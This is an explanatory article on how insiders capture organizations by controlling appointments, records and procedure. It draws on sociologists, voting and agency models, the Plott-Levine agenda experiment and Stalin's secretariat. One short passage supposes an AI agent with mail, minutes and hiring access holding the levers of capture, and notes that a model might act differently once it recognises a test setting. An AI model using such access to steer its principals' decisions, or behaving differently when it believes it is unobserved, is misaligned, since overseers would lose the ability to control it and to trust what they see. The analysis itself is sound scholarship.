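# Capturing organizations from inside through control of appointments, records and procedure

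## What it means to capture an organization from inside

Capture from inside happens when one or more members of an organization gain lasting control of its decisions while its formal rules stay largely in place. It can happen in a political party, a union, a company, a church, a state or a volunteer project. The means are mostly clerical, such as deciding who fills the posts, what goes into the records, who may read them, and how a question reaches a vote. Over time, whoever controls these matters comes to control most other decisions too. The best-known case is Joseph Stalin, who in April 1922 took charge of the Secretariat, the Soviet Communist Party's office for daily business and personnel, and dominated the country by the end of the decade. Historians still disagree about how much the office contributed to his rise.

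### A club and its secretary

The mechanics of capture are easiest to see in a small organization, such as an imaginary rowing club with 100 members and some savings. Forty-five members want to spend the money on a new boat, 30 want to mend the boathouse roof and 25 want lower subscriptions. The secretary wants the boat. She has one vote like everybody else, but she also drafts the agenda for the annual meeting, keeps the membership roll and proposes names for the committee.

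The person who sets a club's agenda can decide a vote by choosing between two ballots that would each look fair to most people in the room. If she asks "Shall the club buy a boat?", the supporters of the roof and subscription plans all vote no, and the boat loses, 55 to 45. If she lists all three plans on one ballot and the money goes to the one with the most votes, the boat wins with the same 45, because the other 55 are split between two plans.

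Now suppose the members insist on the yes-or-no question. Under the club's rules, anyone three months behind with the subscription loses the vote. Fifteen members are behind, of whom twelve oppose the boat and three support it. If the secretary strikes off all fifteen, the opponents still win, 43 to 42. If she first phones the three supporters to remind them to pay, and they do, the supporters win, 45 to 43. In both cases the roll is accurate and nobody has broken a rule.

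The committee matters more in the long run. Its five members handle spending between annual meetings and nominate the officers. Few people in the club know who would be good on the committee, so they approve whatever names the secretary reads out. If three of the five are her friends, she has a majority on the committee even if most of the club doesn't support her, and the committee can nominate her again next year. Historians of the Soviet party call this a circular flow of power, in which a leader appoints officials who then choose or shape the body that keeps the leader in office.

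A secretary begins to capture an organization when she can use her position to decide who the next secretary will be. If she has only rigged one vote about a boat, the annoyed majority can still replace her.

### Three levers, and two kinds of authority

The secretary's tasks correspond to the three levers that make up administrative control: appointments, records and procedure. Appointments cover hiring, promotion, transfer, dismissal and drawing up candidate lists. Records include the membership roll, which determines who counts as a voter, and access to information in the accounts, minutes, correspondence and personnel files. Procedure covers the calling of meetings, quorums, deadlines and, above all, agenda control, the power to choose which options go to a vote and in what order. The levers overlap in practice. For example, a personnel file is a record used mainly to make appointments.

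None of this gives the secretary the right to decide anything. The economists Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, distinguish formal authority, the right to decide under the organization's rules, from real authority, which is effective influence over what the organization decides, with or without that right. In their model, a principal (the boss, the board, here the members' meeting) can always overrule an agent, but does so only when informed enough to prefer something else. The principal learns what the options are worth with probability *E*, and the agent with probability *e*. An informed principal picks the option that suits the principal best. An uninformed principal approves whatever an informed agent suggests, because a blind choice could turn out much worse and the two sides' interests overlap at least a little. So the agent has real authority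 with probability (1 − *E*)*e*. Suppose, with invented figures, that the meeting understands 20 percent of the items and the secretary 90 percent. The secretary then has real authority over 0.8 × 0.9, or 72 percent, of the business. The meeting decides 20 percent for itself, and nothing happens on the remaining 8 percent because neither side is informed.

Aghion and Tirole argue that the agent's share of control rises when the principal is overloaded, decisions are urgent, or several superiors must agree before they can intervene. They see a benefit in this, since agents who expect to get their way work harder at finding good projects. In their analysis, the best-designed organization always has, in a sense, an overloaded principal.

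Capture therefore requires more than real authority, which every competent secretary has. It also requires control over what the members can find out, which the basic model leaves out. In that model, the principal gathers her own information, and the agent does not determine how difficult that is. A secretary who holds the only copy of the accounts does determine it, and that makes her much harder to overrule than one who simply knows more than the members.

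### Telling capture from other changes of control

An insider who captures an organization may make its decisions without ever holding the formal right to make them. A coup, by contrast, takes control by force and sets the rules aside. A buyer of a majority of a company's shares acquires the formal right to control it, usually openly. A lobbyist stays outside and has to persuade whoever makes the decision. The winner of an ordinary election receives formal authority from voters, who can take it back at the next election. These categories can overlap. A fairly elected president can start using appointments, records and procedure to capture the government the day after the inauguration, and someone can use a block of shares to get a first seat on a board.

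Capture is harder to distinguish from legitimate reform, because reformers also replace officials, rewrite agendas and clean up membership rolls. A usable test is whether the members can still reverse the change by the rules. "Members" here means whoever has the last word under those rules, whether shareholders, congress delegates or an electorate. To reverse a change in the rowing club, members must be able to call a meeting without the secretary's consent, check the roll, put their own motion on the agenda, nominate a rival, and see the result carried out. A reform that doubles the secretary's powers passes the test if an ordinary majority could undo it next year, but a seemingly minor amendment about who may call special meetings could fail if it stops members from calling one.

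The test is hard to apply because it depends on what members can do in practice. Fifty-five opponents of the boat who don't have one another's addresses can hardly use their right to reverse the decision. Members who never revolt may be content or may have no means of revolting, and outsiders can't tell which until somebody tries. Many respectable constitutions also deliberately make some decisions hard to reverse, by requiring supermajorities or giving judges long fixed terms. Capture is therefore usually a matter of degree. It helps to look at who gains from the difficulty and whether that person also created it.

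### Weber, Michels and Selznick

Three sociologists wrote the classic accounts, and they explain different parts of the process.

The German theorist Max Weber wrote in *Bureaucracy* (English edition 1968) that a modern office consists of its officials and the files they preserve, in original or draft. Knowledge of the office's rules is a technical expertise that the officials possess. They own none of the buildings or equipment, but they can still steer the organization, because a superior who wants to overrule them must first learn what they know. Elsewhere in *Economy and Society*, the larger work that contains the essay, Weber added that officials strengthen their position by keeping their knowledge and intentions secret, and he regarded the official secret as an invention of bureaucracy.

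Weber observed that an official appointed by a superior depends on that superior for his career, while an elected official is more independent. But "a formal election may hide an appointment", especially where party bosses pick the candidates. Weber also wrote that officials in a pure bureaucracy are loyal to the purpose of the office, not to any person. This loyalty restrains capture, and someone who fills posts with personal followers undermines it without changing the organization chart.

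Robert Michels asked what happens over time to organizations that sincerely want to be democratic. His main case in *Political Parties* (1911) was the German Social Democratic Party, in which he was active from 1902 to 1907, according to Jacobin's *Robert Michels Was a Flawed Theorist of Political Oligarchy* (2024). *Oligarchy*, a selection from Michels's book, begins with organizations that tightly restricted their delegates. Early leagues of Italian farm workers required four-fifths of the votes to elect a chief, sent no representative into wage talks without a written mandate signed by every member, and let any member inspect the accounts at any time. Some English unions chose their delegates by rotation or by lot.

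These devices failed as the work grew. Negotiation and law required skill, so the unions and parties came to need specialists, whom they first paid and later trained. The German party opened a school for its officials in Berlin in 1906. Of the 141 students Michels counted, 52 were already established employees of the labor movement, 49 went straight into party or union jobs, and 40 had to go back to manual work, some of them resentfully. Ordinary members made do with summary reports, and congresses sent the important questions to committees that met in private. Michels wrote that the members' control "becomes purely fictitious", and he stressed that this happens without any special change in the rules.

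The members could not simply remove the officials, partly because they had come to depend on them. Michels thought habit also kept officials in place. In his account, a delegate who has held an office for some time acquires a moral right to it, and an election for one definite purpose turns into a post for life. The encyclopedia entry *Michels, Robert* quotes his slogan for the process: "Who says organization says oligarchy."

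Michels called this a law, but his evidence is too narrow to establish one, since it comes from socialist parties and unions in a few European countries over a few decades. Jacobin, though critical of him, accepts the weaker claim that large parties at least tend to fall under the control of the professional functionaries who rise within them. Part of his reasoning is also out of date. He argued that ten thousand people could not assemble within range of one speaker's voice, but an online community can now put a question to that many members in an afternoon. His argument about expertise and paid staff holds up better. In his account, hardworking officials who believe in the cause are enough to produce rule by a small group, without any plot. He explains less well how one person then comes to control that group.

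Philip Selznick's *The Organizational Weapon* (1952) studies how communist parties took over unions, veterans' groups, youth organizations and other bodies. It centers on the "combat party", a small, trained and disciplined membership that does not quarrel over its aims and goes where its leaders send it. Blumer's *Review of The Organizational Weapon* lists four demands that guide such a party. The party must get into the target organization, neutralize the rival groups competing to lead it, get people to accept the positions the party wins as proper authority, and be able to steer the captured organization. The tactics mostly require patience. A few concealed members try for official posts, discredit the officers who stand in their way, and champion the organization's own goals more vigorously than anyone else.

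Selznick's minority can capture an organization from inside even though it starts outside, because once its members hold posts they have the same means of control as any other insider. They differ from other insiders in that their loyalty lies elsewhere. The book's weakness is its choice of cases. Selznick worked from Leninist writings, official hearings and, it seems, a good deal of federal security material, all of which probably overstate the party's competence. Herbert Blumer, a Chicago sociologist who otherwise admired the book, complained that it gave too little attention to the many occasions when the tactics failed. Without those cases, it is hard to know how dangerous a disciplined minority usually is.

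Writers on AI risk have reason to care about these accounts because an AI agent would start with the access that Selznick's cadre has to win before it can do anything else. An AI agent is an AI system that carries out multi-step tasks with tools such as email, files and software. A firm that asks one to sort the mail, write the minutes, schedule meetings and shortlist applicants has given it much of the rowing secretary's work on the first day. Access meets only one of Selznick's four demands, however, and it does not show whether such a system would have aims of its own to pursue or would serve somebody else's.

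### What each kind of evidence can show

Different questions about capture need very different kinds of evidence, and strong evidence on one question can be almost useless for another.

A formal model can prove, for instance, that under stated assumptions sensible and well-meaning members will rubber-stamp most of what an informed secretary proposes, but it does not show how often real members are in that position. Laboratory experiments help a little because the experimenter can hold the voters' preferences fixed and change only the agenda, though an hour among strangers is a poor substitute for ten years in a party.

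A historian can use a party's own archives to establish who appointed whom, when, and which officials received which documents. Loyalty is harder to establish. An official who owed his post to the Secretariat may have felt grateful, resentful or indifferent, and the list of appointments would look the same in each case. Relying on these files is also circular, because the people under suspicion kept them.

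Case histories of unions, churches and governments give the order of events, which is important for testing the claim that small administrative steps came first and control came later. But they have the same problem that Blumer saw in Selznick's work. People write books about captures that succeeded or failed spectacularly, and rarely about minor attempts that were abandoned, such as a branch secretary trying to pack a committee and giving up after a few months.

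Statistical studies cover ordinary cases as well as dramatic ones. Researchers can compare hundreds of company boards by their share of co-opted directors, meaning those who joined after the current chief executive took office, and see whether the executive fares better where that share is high. The correlation they find could arise without capture, because a chief executive who does well stays longer, which leaves more time for directors to be replaced.

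Online communities and open software projects come closest to having a complete record. Their logs record edits, votes, promotions and bans to the second, so a researcher can count what a historian of the 1920s has to infer. But the public logs omit private chats, the stakes are usually modest, and a disgruntled volunteer can leave with little to lose, unlike a Soviet official.

Tests of AI systems can show what a particular model does when researchers place it in an invented office with invented mail and give it a reason to misbehave. Researchers can repeat the scene a thousand times and change one detail at a time, which no historian can do. But the model might not act the same way in a real office, particularly if it can tell that the test office is not real. Reports from actual deployments avoid that problem but have others. Companies choose what to publish, and few of them look for slow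 shifts in who decides what. Developers also replace their models within months, so a report that found no misconduct may describe a system that nobody uses any more.

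## Models of how offices turn into control, and an experiment on agendas

The rowing-club secretary needed three friends on a committee of five. On a bigger body she would need more friends and more time, and simple arithmetic gives a rough estimate of both. Economists and political scientists have modeled the rest of her job: making proposals, ordering the votes, briefing the people who decide, and keeping her post while doing so. Each model makes assumptions that real organizations may not meet and predictions that evidence could contradict.

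### Filling the seats

Suppose a leader's supporters hold a share *L* of the seats on a governing body. Each year a share *r* of the seats falls vacant at random, and the leader fills a share *p* of those vacancies with supporters. A year later, the supporters who kept their seats make up (1 − *r*)*L* of the body and the new ones make up *rp*, so:

next year's *L* = (1 − *r*)*L* + *rp*

If a leader starts with a tenth of the seats in a body, a fifth of the seats turn over each year, and he fills nine in ten vacancies with supporters, he has a majority in the fourth year. His share rises from 10% to 26%, 39%, 49% and then 57%. The table shows how changing one assumption at a time affects when he gains a majority.

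| Starting from *L* = 0.1 | First year with a majority |
|---|---|
| *r* = 0.2, *p* = 0.9 | 4 |
| *r* = 0.1, *p* = 0.9 | 7 |
| *r* = 0.2, *p* = 0.6 | 8 |
| *r* = 0.2, *p* = 0.5 or less | never |
| *r* = 0.2, *p* = 0.9, and only opponents leave | 3 |
| *r* = 0.2, *p* = 0.9, and a tenth of the remaining supporters defect each year | 5 |
| *r* = 0.2, *p* = 0.9, and a fifth of the remaining supporters defect each year | never |

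In the basic version, *L* drifts toward *p* and stays there. Long terms of office lower *r*, which slows the drift but doesn't change where *L* ends up. Somebody else has to control at least half of the vacancies to keep the leader from ever getting a majority.

A leader in a hurry can add seats instead of waiting for them to empty. Suppose he has 8 supporters on a committee of 27, or 30 percent. If the committee grows to 40 and all 13 new members support him, he has 21 votes, a bare majority, and nobody has lost a seat. But he needs all 13. If only ten prove loyal, he has 18 votes and the new seats are already filled. Enlargement also requires a public decision, usually by the people whose votes it will dilute, while ordinary turnover requires no decision.

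The arithmetic assumes that a person's loyalty never changes, and the last two rows of the table show how much the result depends on that assumption. If a fifth of the leader's remaining supporters defect each year, he can fill nine in ten vacancies indefinitely and never pass 50 percent. Supporters may also defect all at once in a crisis, when he needs their votes most. The arithmetic also ignores the possibility that rivals may notice what he is doing. In the first example, the leader is in the minority for three years while the trend is plain to anyone who counts, and a majority could still take away his control of appointments during that time.

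The arithmetic is correct, but it assumes that appointees back whoever appointed them, which may be false. If members the leader appointed vote against him as often as members who were there before him, the effective *p* is low, however many he appointed.

### Making the only offer

A leader without majority support can still get much of what she wants if she alone decides what people vote on. Romer and Rosenthal (1978), in *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo*, worked out how much. They consider an official, such as a school superintendent, who puts one budget to the voters. If the voters reject it, a fallback set by law takes effect. They call this official the agenda setter and assume she wants the largest budget that will pass. They add that she may sincerely believe the money is good for the community.

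In an invented example, the median voter (the one in the middle when voters are ranked by the budget they want) prefers 50, and the setter wants 100. Every voter prefers whichever budget is closer to the one he wants. If the fallback is 30, the setter can pass 70. Both figures are 20 away from the median voter's 50, and the model assumes that an indifferent voter says yes. Everyone who wants more than 50 prefers 70 to 30. If the fallback is 10, she can pass 90 for the same reason. If the fallback is 50 or more, she can't pass any increase.

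The setter has an advantage only if nobody else can make an offer. If any voter could propose a rival budget, 50 would beat 70 and every other amount, and the fallback would stop mattering. Romer and Rosenthal therefore treat the right to propose as a monopoly, whose holder can extract more from voters when their fallback is worse.

In one of Romer and Rosenthal's examples, a highway department that controls the agenda asks three voters to pay for a new bridge to replace an old one. The voters approve a more expensive bridge when the old one is worse, although in ordinary cost-benefit analysis the best size for a worthwhile new bridge doesn't depend on how bad the old one is. If the old bridge is bad enough, a majority approves a new one so costly that all three voters would rather have a smaller one. Voters can also be better off when the agenda setter may raise some tax without asking them.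 If she must ask for everything, the fallback is no service at all, and she can use that as a threat. Proposals then before the US Congress for "zero-base" budgeting would have made programs justify their whole budget afresh at regular intervals. Romer and Rosenthal thought this might strengthen agencies that Congress was unwilling to close.

The model can be tested on Oregon's school districts, which could levy a certain amount without a vote. The formula for that amount started from each district's tax base in 1916 and grew it by 6 percent a year. The amount therefore varied widely between districts for reasons that had little to do with their current needs, and in many it was zero. If setters have the power described in the model, districts with a small 1916 base should have larger school budgets than otherwise similar districts with a large one. If budgets match what the median voter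 wants, the 1916 base shouldn't matter.

The model covers a single vote with full turnout, in which the setter knows exactly what every voter will accept. Romer and Rosenthal's *Bureaucrats Versus Voters* (1979) adds uncertain turnout and setters who can call a series of elections. Two other simplifications matter more for capture. First, the law fixes the fallback in the model, but an insider can often make it worse. For example, a club secretary can leave the lease renewal until the last week, so that voting no means losing the boathouse. Second, the 1978 paper leaves open whether competition for the setter's job would erode the power that comes with it. A captured organization has little competition for the job, because whoever holds it also influences the appointments.

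### Choosing the order of votes

Even when other people's proposals reach the floor, the chair can gain a lot by choosing their order. Suppose three members of the rowing club's committee are considering a fourth plan besides the usual three. It is the same roof repair, but done by a more expensive builder who is the chair's cousin.

| | Ann | Ben | Cora |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likes best | boat | roof | lower subscriptions |
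| Second | roof | roof by the cousin | boat |
| Third | roof by the cousin | lower subscriptions | roof |
| Likes least | lower subscriptions | boat | roof by the cousin |

The boat beats the roof by two votes to one, the roof beats lower subscriptions, and lower subscriptions beat the boat. This is a majority cycle, in which every plan loses to some other plan, so the result depends on where the voting starts and stops. The chair can put the roof against the boat (the boat wins), then the boat against lower subscriptions (lower subscriptions win), then lower subscriptions against hiring the cousin to mend the roof, which wins with Ann's and Ben's votes. The club pays more than the ordinary price for the roof repair, although every member would rather have paid the ordinary price and all three voted in each round for the plan they liked better.

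McKelvey (1976), in *Intransitivities in multidimensional voting models and some implications for agenda control*, proved that this also happens well beyond small examples. Most real decisions concern amounts, such as how much to spend on boats and how much on the roof, and one can draw the possible decisions as points on a map. Each voter has a favorite point and prefers nearer points to farther ones. If the committee is settling only one amount, the median voter's figure beats every other figure. With two or more amounts, usually no point beats all the others. Every point on the map then belongs to the same cycle, as the online explainer *Intransitivities in Multidimensional Voting* puts it, so a chair can start from any decision and reach any other through a series of majority votes. McKelvey (1979), in *General Conditions for Global Intransitivities in Formal Voting Models*, extended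 the proof to much weaker assumptions, which require only that voters' preferences be continuous and that no two voters' preferences coincide locally. McKelvey concluded that suitable agendas can then reach virtually any point, including points that everybody likes less than some available alternative, as with the cousin's roof.

Taken literally, the theorem implies that anyone who orders the votes can dictate the outcome. Few chairs seem to have that much power, partly because real voters can look ahead, unlike those in the theorem. In the second round Cora votes for lower subscriptions, her favorite, and ends up with the plan she likes least. If she had voted for the boat, it would have won that round and then beaten the cousin. The chair must also know what everyone wants, keep other people's motions off the floor, and have a committee patient enough to sit through all the votes.

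Feld, Grofman and Miller, in *Limits on Agenda Control*, found that the geometry of voters' preferences limits a chair's power to steer decisions. They used the yolk, the smallest circle that touches every line dividing the voters into two halves, to mark roughly where the middle of the group lies. Majority votes strongly tend to move decisions toward that middle, so a chair can move a decision toward the center much more easily than away from it, and plausible agendas will probably end somewhere central.

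Another remedy is to have members vote on one dimension at a time, as in Shepsle (1979), *Institutional Arrangements and Equilibrium in Multidimensional Voting Models*. If the club settles the boat money first and the roof money afterward, each vote concerns a single amount, and the median figure wins both times. Many organizations do something similar when they assign different subjects to different committees. Members who want to limit a chair's control of the agenda should therefore also watch who assigns subjects to committees and whether the chair may bundle subjects together.

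The theorem's main prediction is that the same people with the same wishes will decide differently if someone changes the order of the votes. The model would have little practical value if this were false, and in the 1970s two Californian academics had an unusual opportunity to test it.

### The flying club

Charles Plott and Michael Levine belonged to a large flying club that was about to replace its aircraft and had to decide how many planes to have and of which types. *A Model of Agenda Influence on Committee Decisions* (Plott and Levine, 1978) reports that early discussions had cut the possible fleets from hundreds of thousands to a few hundred, and that members held strong, conflicting opinions about those that remained. The club was to meet once and decide by majority vote. Plott and Levine had preferences of their own and a chance to shape the agenda.

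The agenda split the possible fleets into groups, and each vote eliminated one group. This gives the designer more room to influence the result than a series of votes between individual fleets, because members have to decide how to vote on groups that mix fleets they like with fleets they don't. One member might vote for the group that contains her favorite fleet, while another might vote against the group that contains his least favorite. Plott and Levine modeled each voter as following one of several such rules, each with a certain probability.

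Plott (1986), in *Dimensions of Parallelism*, later wrote that the agenda was meant to lead the club to the fleet one member liked best, and that nobody else in the club knew this. Nobody had tested the theory behind the agenda, and there was little information about what the members really wanted. The club followed the agenda and chose that member's preferred fleet.

One meeting can't prove much, since the club might have chosen the same aircraft under any agenda. Plott and Levine therefore ran a laboratory experiment. A questionnaire sent to the club's members after the decision had given some information about their preferences. The experimenters gave groups of volunteers similar preferences by paying each person an amount that depended on which option the group chose. Nobody knew what the others could earn. The experimenters used letters in place of the fleets, so that views about airplanes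 couldn't affect the votes, and offered fewer options than the club had faced. Where they altered the members' preferences, they tried to make the groups somewhat harder to steer with an agenda. The agenda had the same mathematical form as the club's.

They then kept the preferences fixed and changed the agenda, and the groups' decisions changed too. Plott thought this left little doubt that agendas influence decisions in the laboratory. By 1986, experimenters had tried a variety of preferences without finding an exception to the theory of how people vote.

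In an experiment by Cohen, Levine and Plott, the agenda remained a predominant factor in the result even though the setting encouraged discussion. Several theories suggest that an agenda matters less when members communicate more. Members who talk can discover that most of them want a different result, complain about the agenda and agree on how to vote.

Plott wrote that the question of whether the agenda was responsible for the club's decision "can never be answered", though educated guesses are possible. He argued that to apply the laboratory result to the club, one must accept that the members' preferences were close to those in the experiment, and that the members turned their preferences into votes in the same way as the volunteers. More experiments with other preferences can address doubts about the first assumption. The second is a theory about how people behave, and belief in it is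 partly a matter of judgment. In 1978, Plott and Levine claimed only that their experiments indicated that one could not dismiss the club's decision as an accident. They did not know how wide a range of circumstances would give the agenda such influence.

The club is still a valuable case because the people who shaped the agenda were trying to steer the result and said so afterward. A historian who suspects a party secretary of the same thing usually has to infer both the intention and the effect. But the case involved a single decision about airplanes. No one gained permanent office through it, and members who disliked the fleet could fly elsewhere.

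*Agenda Setting and Reciprocal Vote Trading* (Fischbacher and Schudy, 2010) studied small laboratory committees that voted on a series of separate bills. In some committees the chair chose the order of the bills, and in others it was random. If all the members are purely selfish, the order shouldn't matter, since each votes for the bills that benefit him. But it can matter if some members return favors. Ben may support a bill that only helps Ann, in the hope that she will support his bill when it comes up next. The chair can then use the order to decide who has to do a favor first and who receives it. But members who return favors may also retaliate, and they may vote against a chair who has plainly arranged the order to suit himself. A chair who needs the same colleagues at later meetings may therefore have to use this power sparingly or hide it.

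### Controlling what the superior knows

In Aghion and Tirole's formula, a subordinate's real authority is (1 − *E*)*e*, where *E* is the superior's chance of being informed and *e* is the subordinate's. By this formula, the rowing-club secretary had real authority over 72 percent of the business. The formula holds only if an uninformed superior would rather follow the subordinate's advice than do nothing.

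Suppose the superior's favorite project is worth 100 to her, the subordinate's favorite is worth 30 to her on average, and doing nothing is worth zero. When she is uninformed, she approves what he suggests because 30 is better than nothing, even though she suspects a better project exists. Now suppose some of his possible suggestions would harm her. If the average value of his suggestions falls below zero, she does best to refuse them all, and he loses his 72 percent.

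Aghion and Tirole describe an intermediate case, in which one of the projects the subordinate might want would cost the superior money and the others would not. If he can prove what he knows, she can refuse to sign until he shows that his proposal isn't the harmful project, so her formal authority gives her some protection even when she can't tell the projects apart herself. She loses this check if she can't verify anything he tells her. An organization can apply this by requiring officials to attach evidence to their proposals and normally rejecting those that lack it.

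The formula also shows when a subordinate will want to withhold information from his superior. Count the benefit to him of his own favorite project as 1, and let β be the average benefit to him when the superior picks hers. His expected benefit, ignoring the burden of his effort, is *E*β + (1 − *E*)*e*. Suppose again that *e* = 0.9, and that he holds a file that would raise *E*, her chance of being informed, from 0.2 to 0.6. If their aims differ, with β at 0.3, handing over the file cuts his benefit from 0.78 to 0.54. If their aims are nearly the same, with β at 0.95, it raises his benefit slightly, from 0.91 to 0.93. He gains by sharing only if β is greater than *e*, so a well-informed subordinate will want to share what he knows only if his aims are very close to hers. Members therefore learn least from officials who are both expert and at odds with them, who are also the officials they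 most need to check.

Aghion and Tirole point out that giving such a subordinate the formal right to decide can make him more open, because he no longer fears that his superior will overrule him. In their basic model, an agent with the final say never loses by informing his superior. This remedy is awkward for members who worry about capture, because they have to give up the decision to get the information.

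Timing has similar effects. When a decision is urgent, the superior gains less from investigating, because the benefit of a better choice shrinks while she does so. She is then more likely to approve the proposal with little or no scrutiny, so an official with a proposal she would dislike may want to deliver it late. Aghion and Tirole mention this possibility without modeling it, and note that it could backfire, since a superior who knows the trick will read late papers with special care. They also observe that company directors who wait for the annual report before getting involved usually have to accept it as it stands.

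A superior made up of many people will often check less than a single owner would. If a hundred members share the gain from checking the accounts, a member who spends a weekend on them does all of that work for a hundredth of the benefit. The opposite can happen when a little checking takes each person almost no effort but thorough checking takes a great deal. Many members each checking briefly may then catch more problems than one owner checking at length.

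Testing any of this requires measuring real authority, which Aghion and Tirole admit is difficult. The number of times a superior overrules a subordinate is a poor guide, because subordinates who expect a refusal don't ask. A secretary whom nobody has overruled for ten years may be running the organization, or she may have learned what the board will accept. Aghion and Tirole suggest looking at who benefits from decisions and whom people in the organization court. Their model predicts that subordinates will get more of what they want where the superior has more units to oversee and less time. If a board halved its workload and its decisions kept favoring the same officials, their influence must have come from something other than the board's lack of information.

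### Why colleagues don't stop it in time

All these methods take months or years, and for much of that time the other insiders could throw the leader out. Milan Svolik's *Power Sharing and Leadership Dynamics in Authoritarian Regimes* (2009) offers an explanation for why they often fail to. In his model, a dictator governs with a group of allies who share the benefits of power and can try to remove him in a coup. He is always tempted to take more power at their expense. They can't directly observe whether he is doing so and have to judge from ambiguous signs. The appointment of a new police chief, for example, may be a power grab or a routine change.

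A coup is dangerous for those who attempt it, so the allies don't want to risk one on a mere suspicion. But each power grab they let pass makes the leader stronger and a later coup less likely to succeed. In a simplified version with invented numbers, an ally gets 10 if the leader is keeping to the bargain and 4 if the leader is grabbing power and gets away with it. A successful coup restores the 10, and a failed one leaves the ally with nothing. If coups succeed 60 percent of the time, rebelling is worth 6, and it is the better choice only when the ally is at least two-thirds sure that a grab is under way. After one unpunished grab, the chance of success falls to 50 percent, and the ally needs to be 83 percent sure. After another, it falls to 40 percent. Rebelling is then worth 4, the same as letting the leader take over, so even proof of a grab gives the ally no reason to act.

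Svolik distinguishes two kinds of regime that can result. In a contested autocracy, the dictator's allies can still credibly threaten a coup, which restrains him. In an established autocracy, he has grown too strong for the threat to work. These allies are soldiers and ministers who must use force to remove him, while members of a party committee or company board can vote their leader out. But both groups face a similar problem of acting on unclear evidence. A director who calls for the chief executive's dismissal and loses the vote can expect to be off the board soon.

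The model predicts that insiders remove leaders mostly in their early years, and that leaders who survive those years become steadily harder to remove. Svolik compared this prediction with records of how authoritarian leaders fell. A constant risk of removal would count against the model. A falling risk supports it only weakly, because some leaders may have been strong from the start. As the weak ones are removed, the average risk among the survivors falls even if none of them has gained power. A better test would compare leaders whose colleagues could see what they were doing with leaders whose colleagues could not. On Svolik's account, small grabs for power should succeed less often where other insiders can see appointments, accounts and minutes. If leaders built up power just as easily when colleagues could see them, secrecy would not explain why colleagues failed to stop them.

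### Able deputies and loyal ones

The leader in the appointment model fills most vacancies with supporters, and the arithmetic makes this seem to have no drawback. Georgy Egorov and Konstantin Sonin's *Dictators and Their Viziers* (2011) argues that a ruler may have to give up competence to get loyalty. A deputy who is good at judging situations is also good at judging when to betray his master, so some rulers choose a mediocre deputy even when an able one is available.

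Suppose that plotters approach the deputy from time to time. Half of the plots are strong and would succeed 80 percent of the time with his help, and the other half are weak and would succeed 10 percent of the time. (These figures are invented too.) Failure means death, so he joins only if he thinks the odds are better than 60 percent. An able deputy can tell the plots apart and joins the strong ones. A deputy who can't tell them apart puts the odds at 45 percent every time and never joins. The ruler is therefore safer with the less able deputy, who may be no more loyal than the able one.

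The ruler can't easily fix this by paying for loyalty, because he can honor a promised reward only if he survives, and the deputy is weighing situations in which he might not. A secure ruler, who seldom faces a strong plot, can risk appointing talented deputies. A weak ruler has more reason to give up talent, even though he has the most use for good advice.

This complicates the arithmetic of appointments, because a leader who raises *p* by picking people too dull to betray him ends up with an organization that does its work badly. A business that loses customers or a party that loses elections may find this out quickly, but a church or a ruling party without competitors can keep such people for much longer. The model also implies that the defection rate may not stay constant, since a deputy who is loyal because he doesn't understand the situation may defect once he learns to understand it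 or someone explains it to him.

Egorov and Sonin's model predicts that rulers under threat will have less able deputies than rulers who feel safe, and that able deputies will betray more often when they get the chance. It would count against the model if threatened rulers regularly chose the most capable deputies they could find. This is hard to test because historians tend to judge a minister's ability by how things turned out, and because a weak ruler may have poor deputies simply because able people won't work for him. Rulers can also secure the loyalty of able people by promoting someone who has no following of his own and would fall with the ruler, or someone whose past the ruler could expose. If most of a leader's loyal appointees were both capable and dependent in one of these ways, the trade-off between loyalty and ability would explain little about how he chose them.

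## Stalin's party secretariat, 1922–1929: what the documents show

In the models, a leader gains control by filling vacancies, setting agendas and deciding what his superiors learn. In the Soviet Communist Party of the 1920s, the secretariat did much of this work, and Joseph Stalin ran it from April 1922. The party left rules, resolutions, congress speeches and personnel lists, and historians have had access to far more of its internal papers since the archives began to open in the early 1990s.

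### Who elected whom

The Bolsheviks, who later called themselves Communists, took power in November 1917 and refused to form a coalition with the other socialist parties. Their leaders decided policy inside the party and used the government to carry it out, so whoever controlled the party controlled the state. Gregor (1974), in *Resolutions and decisions of the Communist Party of the Soviet Union*, translates the rules that the party adopted in August 1922. The main central bodies under those rules were these:

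| Body | Who chose it | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| Congress, yearly | Local party conferences, which elected the delegates | Elected the Central Committee, set its size and voted on its reports |
| Central Committee | The congress | Ran the party between congresses and allocated its money and staff |
| Politburo | The Central Committee | Decided political questions |
| Orgburo, five to seven members | The Central Committee | Directed organizational work |
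| Secretariat, three members | The Central Committee, from its own members | Handled daily business |
| Central Control Commission, five members | The congress | Enforced discipline and heard complaints |

On paper, the secretaries' power came from the party's members. Members sent delegates to local conferences, which sent delegates to the congress. The congress elected the Central Committee, which chose the secretaries. The article that set up the Secretariat didn't mention a general secretary, though Stalin had held that title for four months when the party adopted the article.

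The next party body up had to approve each provincial and district secretary. Members had to carry out a higher body's decision before appealing against it. The officials who organized local conferences therefore depended on a body one or two levels above them, the Central Committee, which the delegates from those conferences were supposed to hold to account. Gregor writes that in practice the general secretary exercised this power over the provinces from 1922.

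The leaders also had more direct ways to influence a congress. The Central Committee could exclude a province's elected delegates, and from the spring of 1922 it could let a provincial committee pick delegates without an election. It had already allowed this in Samara, a stronghold of the Workers' Opposition, a group that wanted the trade unions to run themselves. The provincial committee there chose about fifty delegates at its own meeting, which the congress's credentials commission attributed to the "objective conditions" in the province. Every congress also had some delegates who could speak but not vote. According to Gregor, as the center gained more control over local organizations, reliable members tended to become voting delegates, while less reliable ones could only speak.

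### A general secretary for an overloaded party

For the first year and a half after the revolution, Lenin and his colleague Yakov Sverdlov made most of the party's decisions between them and consulted others when they felt the need. The Central Committee hardly functioned. Gregor's counts of meetings show that it recovered for a time and then faded again:

| Period | Central Committee | Politburo | Orgburo |
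|---|---|---|---|
| March to December 1919 | 6 | 29 | 110 |
| September 1920 to March 1921 | 24 | 26 | 47 |
| September to December 1921 | 5 | 44 | 63 |

By the end of 1921, the Orgburo was meeting about every second day, while the committee that was supposed to supervise it met about once a month. The Politburo had too much to do as well, because lower officials had stopped making decisions. At the spring 1922 congress, Lenin complained that the Politburo even had to decide whether to buy tinned meat from a French exporter, and he wanted to relieve it of such details.

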